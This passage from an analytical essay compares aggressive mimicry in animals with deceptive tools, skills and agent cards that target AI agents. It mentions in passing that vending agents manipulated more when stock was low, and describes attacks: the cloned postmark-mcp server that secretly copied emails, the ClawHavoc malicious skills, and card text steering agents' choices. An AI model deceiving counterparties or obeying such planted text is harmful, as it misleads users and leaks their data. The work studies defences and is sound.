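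Nano already chose correctly 84% of the time when it read prose without praise, so the fields helped it mainly by weakening the effect of praise. For mini, only removing the praise helped. With the 300 MB file, nano's success rose from 28% in prose with praise to 70% with fields alone, but it still chose the 5 MB tool in the other 30% of trials. Wang suggests that registries state limits in the units that tasks use, which would spare the agent the conversion.

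Wang recommends that registries publish limits as fields, hide sales text from agents until they have chosen, and randomise the order of listings. Random order would stop a provider from gaining by its place in the list, though it would not help any one client choose better. Wang did not test a registry that did all three.

A provider can also enter a false number in a field, and Wang did not test ways of verifying these numbers. Shi and colleagues propose that registries require evidence before publishing a tool and reject clear mismatches between its description and code. These checks would catch a missing approval step but not a tool that runs as described and returns wrong answers. Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording cannot solve the problem, because nothing ties a description to what the tool does. They propose giving agents records of how each tool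 has behaved in use. Other agents would supply these records, and a trusted third party or a decentralised system would combine them. A registry that relied on such records would need a way to tell whether the agents supplying them were honest.

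## Fireflies, cleaner fish and cuckoos: how mimics exploit trusting receivers

In the Gemini markets, buyers selected the contact database only while its description copied those of the product scrapers they were choosing. Biologists call such copying mimicry. It involves three parties: a mimic, the model it imitates, and the receiver it deceives. The receiver responds to the mimic because it usually benefits from responding the same way to the model.

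In protective (Batesian) mimicry, a harmless animal resembles one that predators avoid, as a hoverfly resembles a wasp. In aggressive mimicry, a predator or parasite resembles something harmless or attractive to its victim, so the victim lets it approach or even goes to meet it. A bird that mistakes a hoverfly for a wasp misses a meal, but the victim of an aggressive mimic can lose part of a fin or its life. An agent that calls a falsely described tool is like the victim of an aggressive mimic, because responding to the deception harms it.

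### Fireflies that answer another species

Male fireflies of the genus Photinus flash as they fly, and receptive females in the vegetation flash back. Females of another genus, Photuris, imitate this reply and eat the males that come to them. The males provide both food and defensive toxins that Photuris cannot make. In some Photuris species, a single female can imitate the replies of several kinds of prey, depending on which male is signalling.

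Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, measured how well this works in a forest in central Mexico. They made 92 observations of hunting females, totalling 57 hours. In 83 of them, the female exchanged signals with at least one male, and females that had more exchanges drew more males to within 5 cm, close enough to attack. Only nine observations ended in a capture, and because many females attracted several males, the risk to each male was even lower. Some females attacked as many as six times in a night, but all nine captures came on a female's first attack.

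The males' behaviour may explain the low figure. Males courting their own species fly straight to the female. Near a Photuris female, they often hovered less than a metre away for several minutes, exchanging signals without coming closer, and those that landed walked towards her slowly. If she moved towards a male, he usually dropped several centimetres, and she did not follow. The females seemed to deceive the males in other ways too. They pressed their lanterns against the leaf, which may hide how much larger they are than Photinus females, and they usually went dark before attacking.

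The contrast with ordinary courtship rests on the researchers' informal observations, so nobody has shown that caution saves the males. The researchers may also have missed some successful hunts early in the night, but most earlier counts were low too. In one predatory species, the capture rate was 4%, 9%, 20% or 54%, depending on the prey. Maquitico and colleagues suggest that prey are under stronger pressure to improve than predators are, because a male that fails to escape dies, while a female that fails to catch him only misses a meal.

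### A katydid that answers songs it has never met

Fireflies of the two genera are related, which may have made the imitation easier to evolve, but the spotted predatory katydid of inland Australia is unrelated to the cicadas it deceives. A receptive female cicada flicks her wings in response to a cue in the male's song. The flick lasts about a thousandth of a second and has no distinctive sound, so the male recognises it by its timing. Marshall and Hill (2009), in *Versatile Aggressive Mimicry of Cicadas by an Australian Predatory Katydid*, measured delays of 29 to 68 milliseconds between cue and flick in a few species. They could attract males of many species by snapping their fingers within about 100 milliseconds of the cue.

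The katydid makes a click instead. In a two-minute field recording, all 108 of its clicks followed the cue in a cicada's song, and the delay in a sample of ten averaged 58 milliseconds. Marshall and Hill then tested katydids with caged cicadas and recorded songs from 26 cicada species, including the one in the field recording. The katydids clicked mostly at the right points for 22 species, and did so more than 90% of the time for 18 of them. Some of these cicadas live in New Zealand or the United States, where no katydid of this species could have met them.

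Marshall and Hill think the katydid needs only a few general rules. In most of these cicadas, the cue is fairly short and stops abruptly. A katydid that clicks after any such sound will usually click at the right time, without recognising the species or learning its song. The rule can fail. With one New Zealand species, only one of 25 clicks came at the right point.

The katydid succeeds because the male cicada checks when a reply comes but almost nothing about who made it. Similarly, checking a tool's output against a schema doesn't show whether the answer is right. It is unclear how much the katydid gains from this mimicry in nature. It readily attracted and ate cicadas in cages, but in the wild Marshall and Hill saw it attract only one male, which escaped.

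That male's species was also unusually hard to attract by finger-snapping, and one badly timed snap made its males wary. Marshall and Hill suggest that predation by katydids may have favoured this caution. They also propose that cicadas might evolve false cues as a defence. A female cicada would ignore a false cue, but a katydid would answer it and expose itself, in the same way that an agent would expose itself by claiming a skill the client had just invented.

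### False cleaners on the reef

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse eats parasites off other fish. These clients invite it by holding still in a characteristic pose. The false cleanerfish, a blenny, looks much like the wrasse but bites pieces out of fins. According to *Who Resembles Whom*, a survey of look-alikes among reef fish, clients pose for the blenny as they do for the wrasse, and even young wrasses occasionally do so. A blenny sometimes bites the same client several times in quick succession before the client starts to avoid it. Experienced clients learn to tell the two species apart, and avoid or attack the blenny.

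The blenny also eats tubeworms, clams and fish eggs, so it doesn't depend on deception. Fujisawa, Sakai and Kuwamura (2020), in *The false cleanerfish relies on aggressive mimicry to bite fish fins*, compared two Japanese islands with similar numbers of potential victims. Where worms and clams were plentiful, small blennies bit fins a median of about 1.3 times per half hour, and fin-biting made up a median of 10% of their feeding. Where this food was scarce, the medians were 6 times and 83%, though that group contained only five small fish. The blennies' success rate hardly differed between the islands, so they deceived more because they had less other food, much as the vending agents manipulated more when their stock was low. Blennies longer than about 7 cm rarely bit fins on either island. Looking like the wrasse may still protect these larger fish from predators, though Fujisawa and colleagues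 note that nobody has tested this experimentally.

The bluestriped fangblenny imitates young cleaner wrasses and tears scales and flesh from other fish. Cheney and Côté (2005), in *Frequency-dependent success of aggressive mimics in a cleaning symbiosis*, found that its attacks succeeded more often where mimics were rarer relative to real cleaners, and also where potential victims were more numerous. They suggest that when there are many potential victims, each one meets mimics too seldom to learn to avoid them.

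Mimics do better near the animals they imitate, and those animals do worse. Côté and Cheney (2004) report in *Distance-dependent costs and benefits of aggressive mimicry in a cleaning symbiosis* that fangblennies met nearly twice as many potential victims near young cleaner wrasses as elsewhere. When fangblennies were present, the wrasses had fewer clients and spent less time feeding. An honest provider has the same reason to care about nearby impostors, even if its own clients never call one.

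These comparisons don't show whether the resemblance attracts victims or the mimic just benefits from being near a model that attracts them. White (2024), in *Deceptive pollinator lures benefit from physical and perceptual proximity to flowers*, separated the two effects in an Australian spider whose yellow or white bands lure insects. White placed yellow flowers either 60 cm or 430 cm from the webs of 96 spiders. With flowers nearby, yellow spiders intercepted about 3.5 insects an hour and white ones about 2.5. With distant flowers, each colour intercepted about 1.8. Nearby flowers therefore brought more prey to spiders of either colour. Matching the flowers' colour added a modest benefit, but only when the flowers were close enough for insects to confuse spider and flower.

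Johnson and Hull (2006), in *Interactions between fangblennies (Plagiotremus rhinorhynchus) and their potential victims*, doubt that fangblennies deceive their victims much. They watched 14 fangblennies on an Indonesian reef. The fangblennies ignored 64% of the fish that posed to be cleaned, and only 7.4% of their attacks on posing fish succeeded, compared with 71.6% of surprise attacks. Johnson and Hull suggest that the disguise mainly fools the adult cleaners, which then let the fangblenny hunt where potential victims are plentiful. That would explain why fangblennies do well near cleaners. But if victims ignored the disguise, it is harder to see why attacks would succeed less often where mimics are common.

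### How many mimics a receiver can tolerate

A simple rule predicts this effect of numbers. Let q be the share of signals that come from mimics. A receiver that responds gains B if the sender is a true model and loses L if it is a mimic, and a receiver that ignores the signal gets nothing. Responding pays on average if

(1 − q)B − qL > 0,

which rearranges to

q < B/(B + L).

With B = 1 and L = 9, a receiver should respond only if mimics send fewer than 10% of the signals. With L = 50, the limit is 1/51, or about 2%. The contract agent uses the same rule for delegating, but expresses it as a minimum chance of success instead of a maximum share of mimics.

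Mimics make responding less worthwhile even below the limit. The average gain from responding is B − q(B + L), which falls linearly from B, when there are no mimics, to zero at the limit. With B = 1 and L = 9, a mimic share of 5% halves the gain. Above the limit, receivers should ignore every sender, so honest senders get no response either.

Mimics can thus do well while they are rare but do worse as they spread. If their numbers respond to their success and receivers adjust quickly, the share of mimics should approach the limit, where responding to the signal gains receivers nothing on average. Real receivers adjust more slowly because they have to learn q from their own encounters, and the crowded reefs suggest that a victim with few such encounters may keep trusting for too long.

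The risk of responding depends on the share of signals that come from mimics, which can be far larger than the share of senders that are mimics. If 2% of senders are mimics but each signals five times as often as a true model, mimics send about 9% of the signals. With L = 50, a receiver that counted senders would think responding was just about safe, even though the mimics' share of signals was more than four times the limit.

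A receiver can also respond to a signal in a way that reduces the loss if it is false. Suppose a male firefly that approaches a mimic escapes nine times in ten. If dying is 50 times as bad for him as a mating is good, his average loss from approaching a mimic equals the value of five matings, and the share of mimics he can tolerate rises from 2% to about 17%. The escape rate is only illustrative, and hovering as he approaches takes time and energy. But the calculation shows why a cautious approach can be better than either trusting every answer or giving up on courtship. A client agent can similarly limit what a bad tool can do, for instance by running it in a sandbox.

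Protective mimics can greatly outnumber their models before predators start ignoring the warning signal. A bird that gains 1 from eating a hoverfly and loses 9 from biting a wasp should attack striped insects only if more than 90% of them are hoverflies. By contrast, when aggressive mimics do the same relative harm, receivers stop responding once mimics send one in ten of the signals.

### Why receivers accept imperfect copies

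So far the receiver could not tell a mimic from a model at all. Usually there is some cue, though an unreliable one. Signal detection theory describes how to use such a cue. A receiver that observes a feature x should respond if

(share of mimics with x) / (share of models with x) < (1 − q)B/(qL).

The left side is a likelihood ratio, so this is Bayes' rule with the stakes added.

Suppose 80% of mimics have a visible flaw, such as a glow slightly too large for the species, and 10% of true models have it too. With B = 1, the receiver's best policy depends on q as follows.

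| Loss from a mimic | Limit on q without the cue | Respond to all signals, flawed or not, if q is below | Respond only to signals without the flaw if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 1.4% | 33% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.25% | 8.3% |

Using the cue raises the share of mimics that a receiver can tolerate from 10% to 33% when L = 9, and from 2% to about 8% when L = 50. But when mimics are very rare, the receiver should ignore even a flaw it sees clearly. With L = 9 and q = 1%, about 92% of flawed signals still come from true models, so the receiver would lose more by rejecting them all than by accepting the few mimics among them.

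Most cues vary by degree, so the receiver has to choose how strict to be. Suppose the appearances of models and mimics follow bell curves of equal width, with averages two standard deviations apart, and L is again 9. If mimics send 30% of the signals, the best cutoff accepts 63% of models and 5% of mimics. If they send 10%, it accepts 84% of models and 16% of mimics. If they send 1%, it accepts 99% of models and 58% of mimics. A rare mimic therefore gains less from a better disguise, because a well-adapted receiver already accepts it more than half the time.

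A receiver may also never learn to recognise a poor mimic, because avoiding a doubtful animal doesn't show it whether it was right to do so. McLean and Herberstein (2021), in *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, studied Australian spiders and insects that imitate ants, which many predators avoid. To represent a predator, they trained a statistical classifier on the walking paths of ants, mimics and other small animals. It classed 74% of the mimics as prey. When they left mimics out of the training, as if the predator had never risked attacking one, it classed only 56% of them as prey. In a simulation where the predator learned only from its own attacks, it recognised over 70% of mimics when they made up a third of the animals it met, but 58% when they made up a twentieth.

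However, the predator with less information was better at avoiding ants. The classifier mistook 3% of the ants for prey when the mimics were missing from its training, compared with 47% with full training. If ants are dangerous enough, the predator with less information does better overall, even though it misses many meals. The same study also compared body shapes. There, the classifier with full training misclassified few ants, so a predator that could see an animal's shape might not face this trade-off.

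Some copies look imperfect only to people, because a mimic needs to match only the features that its receiver can perceive and uses. Pierotti, Wandycz and colleagues (2020), in *Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish*, modelled how two predatory reef fish and the species they were thought to mimic would look to the small goby and shrimp that the predators eat. One pair would look similar enough to the prey for mimicry to be plausible, but the other would not, although human observers had proposed both. Someone judging whether two tool descriptions are confusingly similar would likewise have to test the agents that read them.

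### Eggs that differ from one female to the next

A cuckoo lays its eggs in another bird's nest and leaves the host to raise the chick. The cuckoo's eggs imitate the host's own, so the host is both the model and the receiver. Natural selection can therefore make the host's eggs harder to copy, whereas client fish have no control over what a cleaner looks like.

The African cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of the fork-tailed drongo, an African songbird. Each female drongo lays one type of egg all her life, but the types differ greatly between females. Eggs may be white or reddish-brown, and plain, speckled or blotched. A female therefore only has to judge whether an egg looks like her own, not whether it looks like a drongo's.

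Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, tested this defence in southern Zambia. Cuckoo eggs there vary as much as drongo eggs and match them almost perfectly on average. A statistical method using colour and pattern measurements assigned about two thirds of the eggs to the right species, compared with half expected from guessing. The researchers swapped one egg in each of 114 drongo nests for another drongo's egg, choosing a similar one where possible. The drongos rejected 76 of these eggs. An overall measure of how far an egg's pattern differed from the female's own explained their choices better than any single feature.

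Lund and colleagues used that measure to simulate 1,000 cuckoo eggs arriving in randomly chosen nests, and predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of them. When they gave every egg the average pattern for its species, the predicted rejection rate fell to 35.9%. The gap comes from variation between females, since the average cuckoo egg is the same in both cases. The exact percentages are less certain, because they had only 28 cuckoo eggs and the measure explained about 30% of the variation in the drongos' decisions.

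The defence works because each female cuckoo lays one type of egg, which cannot match every nest. At the predicted rejection rate, hosts would accept about 1.3 of the 20 eggs a cuckoo might lay in a year, and predators would take most of those nests. A mimic would not face this limit if it could inspect each nest and repaint its egg to match, as a provider can rewrite a listing.

Stricter hosts also reject more of their own eggs, a mistake the host made in six of the 114 drongo experiments. Signal detection theory predicts this tradeoff for any host that uses a stricter cutoff to accept fewer foreign eggs. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (Dixit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a host that makes fewer errors of both kinds. The study covered four hosts of another brood parasite, the cuckoo finch. The eggs of one host, the zitting cisticola,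 fall into distinct categories: the background is blue or white, the markings are small or large, and their shade is pale or dark. Six of the eight possible combinations occur.

In field tests, cisticolas rejected 51 of 52 foreign eggs from a different category and accepted 35 of 38 from the same category as their own. They lost only one of their own eggs in 90 experiments. The tests used an unusually large number of matching eggs, so Dixit and colleagues also estimated how many random foreign eggs each host would accept. The estimate was about 15% for cisticolas and more than 35% for each of the other three hosts. The 15% is close to the one in six that would match by chance if all six categories were equally common. A female's own eggs almost always share a category, so she can reject every other category without risking many of her own.

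The best defence may thus depend on how distinctive a host's eggs already are, since a host with distinctive eggs can rely on a cruder comparison. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared three cuckoo finch hosts and found that hosts with more variable eggs were less discriminating.

*Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* tracks the eggs of the cuckoo finch and another of its hosts, the tawny-flanked prinia, from 1970 to 2020. The parasite's eggs evolved rapidly, but the prinia's changed too, so the mimicry remained imperfect.

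Egg patterns may vary for reasons other than defence against parasites. *Interclutch variability in egg characteristics in two species of rail* lists possible reasons for markings, including camouflage and stronger shells, and notes that birds in crowded colonies may need distinctive eggs to find their own nests. Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015) offer evidence for the defensive explanation in *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures with elevated information*. They used entropy, which measures how hard a trait is to predict, and found that the eggs of parasitised species carry more information about which female laid them. The swapping experiments show that hosts use the differences today, whatever first produced them.

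### A call learned inside the egg

The superb fairy-wren of Australia seems to use a secret instead of a visible signature. Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues (2012), in *Embryonic learning of vocal passwords in superb fairy-wrens reveals intruder cuckoo nestlings*, found that females call to their eggs, and that the nestlings' begging calls contain an element of their mother's call, which they describe as a password. Scientific American reported at the time that biologists already knew fairy-wrens discriminate against cuckoo nestlings with foreign calls, but not that young wrens learn the right call before hatching.

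Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues moved eggs between nests to separate learning from inheritance. The nestlings' calls resembled the foster mother's more than the genetic mother's, so most of the resemblance seems to come from learning, though inheritance may contribute. The calls of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo nestlings were the least similar. The researchers also played recordings to adults, which responded more to the begging calls of young hatched in their own nest than to those of other wrens or cuckoos.

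A cuckoo in the egg can presumably hear the call too, so the secret depends on timing. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Forging a New Link*, the mother starts calling on about the tenth day of incubation, which gives her own embryos five days to learn the call before they hatch and a cuckoo only two. The researchers conjecture that two days may be too short. If they are right, cuckoos could overcome the defence by learning faster or laying earlier.

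It is also unclear how well the password protects wrens in practice. National Geographic's *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks* notes that very few of the nests Colombelli-Négrel studied had cuckoos, and that earlier work by the biologist Naomi Langmore found that wrens abandoned only 40% of nests with a cuckoo. Sonia Kleindorfer, who led the password research, suggested that wrens' ability to recognise their calls, or cuckoos' ability to copy them, may change over the years. The threshold rule offers another possible explanation. A wren that abandons a nest by mistake loses her whole brood, so in years when cuckoos are rare she may do better to keep feeding a nestling whose call is slightly wrong.

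## Imitation tools and signed agent cards

An imitator can copy a software tool's name, documentation and even working code. Postmark, a company that sends email for other firms' software, keeps the code for its MCP server, "postmark-mcp", on GitHub, a site where developers share source code. The server lets an AI assistant send messages and use templates. In September 2025 an outside developer put a copy on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, under the same name. Postmark states that it had never published the server there, so a user who searched npm for the company's tool would have found the imitation.

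According to Koi, the security company that exposed the imitation, fifteen versions of it did exactly what the original did. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address outside the user's control. The assistant saw only that its email had been sent. Koi's monitoring software flagged the package because its behaviour had changed between versions. The developer did not reply to Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept running.

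Koi says the developer earned trust through a real name, a profile full of genuine projects, and a tool that had worked for fifteen versions. It also says users had come to rely on the tool over months, but the dates do not support this. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and the malicious version on 17 September, and users downloaded the package 1,643 times in all. The Hacker News (2025) gives the same date for the malicious version. The fifteen good versions therefore covered about two days. A high version number does not show a long track record, because a publisher can raise it as fast as it can upload files.

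A client that had tested the tool on 16 September would have approved it. The working code was good evidence that the tool could send email, but no evidence of what the developer would do the next day.

Others have since used the same trick. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a package that used the name of the official MCP server for Postgres databases without the publisher's prefix. The package began sending out information about the user's machine as soon as the user installed it.

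### Hundreds of copies from a few accounts

Imitators have been most active in registries of agent skills. A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, often with some scripts, that teaches an agent a task. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) that a skill runs on the user's own machine with all the user's privileges. A user who trusts a false description can therefore lose passwords and files as well as get a wrong answer.

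At the start of February 2026, Koi (2026) reported on all 2,857 skills in ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the OpenClaw agent. It found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them from a single campaign that it named ClawHavoc. Twenty-nine had names that were misspellings or variants of "ClawHub". Others posed as video summarisers, cryptocurrency trackers or finance tools, and later ones posed as security scanners. Their professional-looking documentation included an instruction to install an extra program first, and that program was the malware. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

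*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a higher count by another security team, which by 5 February had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers gave their skills names close to those of popular ones, then inflated the malicious skills' download counts and ratings so that the marketplace ranked them above the real ones. On ClawHub the attackers had falsified the download counter, whereas the sales figures that swayed GPT-4o in the shopping experiments were only text in a listing. To publish, they needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, and nobody verified who they were.

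Larger surveys found far lower rates. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two other registries and found 4,287 with suspicious patterns. They ran each of these in an isolated environment baited with fake passwords. Two researchers then reviewed those that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected. A single actor had made 54.1% of the malicious skills from a template that impersonated known brands. Of the 157, 73.2% behaved in ways that a user could not have inferred from the description. One of the worst presented itself as a calculator. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

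The true number is probably higher. Each test run lasted at most a minute, and 93% of a sample of unconfirmed candidates contained triggers that had not fired in that time, though the study does not establish how many of those candidates were harmful. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills and confirmed 400 as malicious, found in all seven registries it covered. Three of those registries already had their own security measures, and they held 262 of the 400.

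By the threshold rule for mimics, when 12% of skills are malicious, installing one at random is worthwhile only if a malicious skill does less than about seven times as much harm as an honest one does good. When 0.16% are malicious, the harm could be about 600 times the benefit. But few clients choose at random, and false ratings raise the chance of meeting an imitator well above imitators' share of the listings.

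Most malicious skills seem to come from very few sources. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 from ClawHub and found that they reflected a few large campaigns. *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 cases, notes that attackers republish the same skill under new names and authors. A client that avoids one bad publisher may therefore meet the same attacker under another account.

### What 310 agent cards contain

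A registry can scan a skill's code, but an agent behind an A2A card runs on its provider's computers, so a client can usually examine only the card before the first call. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked the standard location for such cards on 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. Two annotators read all of them independently and agreed on 300. After discussing the other ten, they judged 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

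The malicious card advertised Einstein, an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies. It claimed 94.7% accuracy and said that for such tasks "Einstein should be the top recommendation". The text reads much like ordinary advertising and contains no direct order, but it was aimed at the agent making the choice. Faghih and colleagues had tested almost the same technique in tool descriptions.

The annotators judged only the text, so a benign label means they saw no sign of manipulation. It doesn't show whether the agent can do what its card lists. They would have passed the card of the agent that garbled the indemnification clauses. The survey also did not cover cards that companies exchange privately or keep in their own registries.

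Guirao Aguilera and colleagues then asked nine language models to judge the same cards. The models flagged between 82.1% and 100% of the 28 cards that the annotators distrusted, and between 0.7% and 46.5% of the benign ones. Because 28 cards is a small sample, the researchers also built two sets of attacks. They made 600 altered cards by inserting ten kinds of manipulation into 60 benign ones, and they invented another 260 cards. Models had to call the cards designed to be malicious "malicious", not just "suspicious". The table shows results for five of the nine models.

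| Judge | Distrusted real cards flagged | Benign real cards flagged | Altered copies caught | Invented cards caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 42.7% |

A high detection rate is of little use if the judge also flags half the honest cards. Phi-4 flagged every distrusted card, but it was only about twice as likely to flag a distrusted card as a benign one, and the annotators distrusted fewer than a fifth of the cards it flagged. This likelihood ratio was about 18 for GPT-5.5 and about 116 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Mistral Nemo flagged 27 of the 28 distrusted real cards but only about a quarter of the invented ones, so a judge that looks adequate on today's cards may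 fail once attackers make an effort.

One of the ten manipulations was a false or misleading skill. The judges caught between 13% and 98% of these in the altered copies, depending on the model. They saw only the text, so they must have relied on the claim's wording or its poor fit with the rest of the card. If an agent that summarises contracts badly claims to summarise them well, its card contains no such clue.

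### What a signature proves

A2A lets a provider sign its card but does not require it. The provider keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Its software combines the private key with the exact text of the card to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that whoever made the signature held the private key and that nobody has changed the text since. Without the private key, nobody can in practice produce a signature that passes. In the terms used earlier, a valid signature is an index of holding the key, which makes it a better mark of identity than a drongo's egg pattern, which a cuckoo can match by luck.

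The client must still check that the signature was made with the right organisation's key. The developer who copied Postmark's server could have signed the copy with his own key, and the signature would have been valid. Only a client that required Postmark's key would have rejected it. Someone therefore has to establish which key belongs to which organisation.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, propose a system of registries with three levels of identity checks. At the basic level, a client checks the certificates for the connection and the agent's registered identity. The enhanced level adds a public log that would reveal secret changes to the registration. At the advanced level, the client also confirms that the agent's domain name, its entry in the internet's address system and its public key belong together. The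 registry also distributes each agent's description of its abilities, but a client could complete all three levels without learning whether that description is true, even though Zhang and colleagues list false capability claims among the dangers that agents face.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also note that a signature shows who published a card, but that a correctly signed card may still be deceptive. The signature does not prove which model the agent runs on either.

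A signature can still make a false claim riskier, because the provider can't easily deny having written it. In Kartik's model of lying costs, that would matter only if somebody later compared the claim with the agent's work and penalized the provider for the difference.

### A false claim about a rival

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested how a signature affects an agent's judgement. An agent had to choose one of two software packages to add to a project. One pair was connreef and poolwarden. The registry's own data favoured connreef, which had a release fourteen months more recent and 69 times as many weekly downloads. But poolwarden's publisher falsely claimed in its description that poolwarden was the maintained successor and that development of connreef had stopped, and the agent installed poolwarden.

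The researchers built 72 such cases from 24 pairs of packages, varying how strongly the registry's data favoured the honest one. Without a signature, the false claim succeeded in all 72. With a valid signature on the dishonest package, it succeeded in 69, a difference that could easily be chance. In 36 of the 72 replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature showed only that the package came from its publisher, but the model treated it as support for the publisher's claim about somebody else's package.

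Telling the agent who was speaking did not help much either. The table shows how often the false claim succeeded with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite when the researchers changed how the description appeared.

| What the agent saw | False claims that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The plain description | 72 of 72 |
| The description as a quotation from its publisher | 72 of 72 |
| The same, plus a warning that publishers' claims are unverified | 51 of 72 |
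| A notice around the false sentence, telling the agent not to base its choice on it | 3 of 72 |
| The description without the false sentence | 0 of 72 |

When the description appeared as a quotation, the model would attribute it to the publisher, then reason as if it were established fact. The notice worked much better, but in one reply the model mistook it for an official warning from the registry about the honest package.

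Louck and colleagues therefore propose a rule they call standing. A publisher has standing to make a claim if the claim is about its own product, or if the platform has authorised it to make claims of that kind. The system removes sentences that make claims without standing before the agent reads them. For example, the publisher of poolwarden may describe how poolwarden works but may not announce that connreef has been discontinued. To apply the rule, the system needs to identify a sentence's author, which the registry already records, and its subject, which a language model works out. It doesn't need to check whether development of connreef has really stopped, which a registry usually can't do.

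A check based on this rule flagged all 72 dishonest descriptions, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had written every one of them to make a claim about a competitor. The stronger evidence is that the check flagged only 6 of 645 pairings of real listings (0.9%). Removing the flagged sentences stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had succeeded on two models and changed none of 348 honest choices. Individual verdicts were less reliable. Two language models flagged similar shares of the real listings but agreed on only two of the eight that either one flagged.

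The rule also blocks true statements. If a maintainer warns that a rival's package contains a security hole, the system would delete the warning because it is a claim about someone else's product. Louck and colleagues suggest that platforms authorise recognised security teams to make such claims, but someone would then have to decide which teams qualify and settle disputes between them.

The rule cannot settle whether a self-description is true, because the speaker and the subject are always the same. The contact database in the Gemini markets had a description that presented it as a product scraper and didn't mention its rivals, so a system that enforced standing would have left the description unchanged. Louck and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of ToolHijacker, an attack that works by refining the description of the attacker's own tool. In the one attack that survived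 in their test, the publisher praised its own package in the second sentence.

The registered owner of a product's name can be an imitator, as happened with "postmark-mcp" on npm. The rule would have let him describe the package as he liked. If Postmark had used its own listing to warn users about the package, the rule would have removed the warning unless npm had authorised Postmark to give it.

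### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

In these cases, as on the reef, imitators copied the features that receivers rely on, and the organisation they imitated suffered too. Postmark had to tell its customers that it had nothing to do with the theft. But the animals' defences depend on limits that software doesn't have.

When mimics multiply by breeding, their share of signals changes slowly enough for receivers to adjust, at least roughly. A cuckoo lays only a few eggs, all of one type, but a single ClawHub account published 677 skills. An attacker with a template can push the mimics' share far above what receivers can tolerate before any of them learns to be careful, and then leave. The receivers' later caution mainly affects honest newcomers, whose accounts look just like the attacker's did.

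A software copy can also have no flaw for a receiver to detect, as with the first fifteen versions of the imitation server. But mass copying can make imitations easier to find. The 335 ClawHavoc skills used nearly identical methods, so investigators who understood one could find the others. A registry can also delete them all at once, whereas a fish that has learned to avoid a false cleaner can't remove it from the reef.

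A genuine tool can later become harmful while keeping the same name and publisher. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider the case where an attacker takes over an honest provider's domain and replaces its agent card. The attacker would then benefit from any approval that clients had given the provider. If the attacker also obtained the private key, the new card would carry a valid signature.

Approval should therefore apply to one version of a tool, not to its name. A client that runs the code itself can keep the approved version and compare each new one with it before updating, much as Koi's software did. This comparison fails if the approved version downloads further instructions while it runs. *MalSkillBench* describes a skill that, after a single use, made the agent download and run new code in every later session, even if the user never used the skill again. With a remote agent, the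 client has no copy to keep, and the provider can change the agent at any time.

Receivers also differ less from one another than drongos do, since agents that run the same language model read a listing in much the same way. If each wording of a false listing has a 5% chance of deceiving a receiver, it will deceive about 50 of 1,000 receivers that judge independently. But if all 1,000 run one model that always reacts to a wording in the same way, an imitator can test wordings on its own copy of the model, whereas a cuckoo has to lay an egg for every attempt. After 60 tests, the imitator has a 95% chance of having found a wording that deceives every receiver.

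Real agents are less uniform than this, because their instructions differ and their answers vary from run to run. The choice of model still matters a lot. When Louck and colleagues tested their false claims on thirteen more models, the success rate ranged from zero to 87.5%. GPT-5.5 was never deceived in 24 cases, Claude Opus 5 was deceived in 10 of 24, and Mistral Nemo in 63 of 72. Larger models were not consistently safer. When many clients depend on one model, its developer can correct an error for all of them with a single update. Until then, a client can gain some of the protection that varied eggs give drongos by having another company's model read the listing too. An imitator would then need wording that deceives both models, which is harder only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

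## Degrees, wasp faces and deer roars: why some signals stay honest

Imitators of tools and skills can copy whatever a client looks at, because copying takes almost no effort. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that making a signal expensive or difficult to send is not enough to make it reliable. It models employers who cannot tell how productive an applicant is until some time after hiring.

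### A degree that teaches nothing

In Spence's model, one type of applicant produces 1 for the employer and the other produces 2. Employers pay each applicant what they expect that person to produce. Applicants can choose any amount of education, y, which costs the less productive type y and the more productive type y/2, counting effort and time as well as money. Education does not make anyone more productive in the model.

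Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Applicants then choose either no education or exactly y*, because any other amount costs more without raising their pay. The table shows what they have left after paying for their education.

| | No education | y* units |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant who produces 1 | 1 | 2 − y* |
| Applicant who produces 2 | 1 | 2 − y*/2 |

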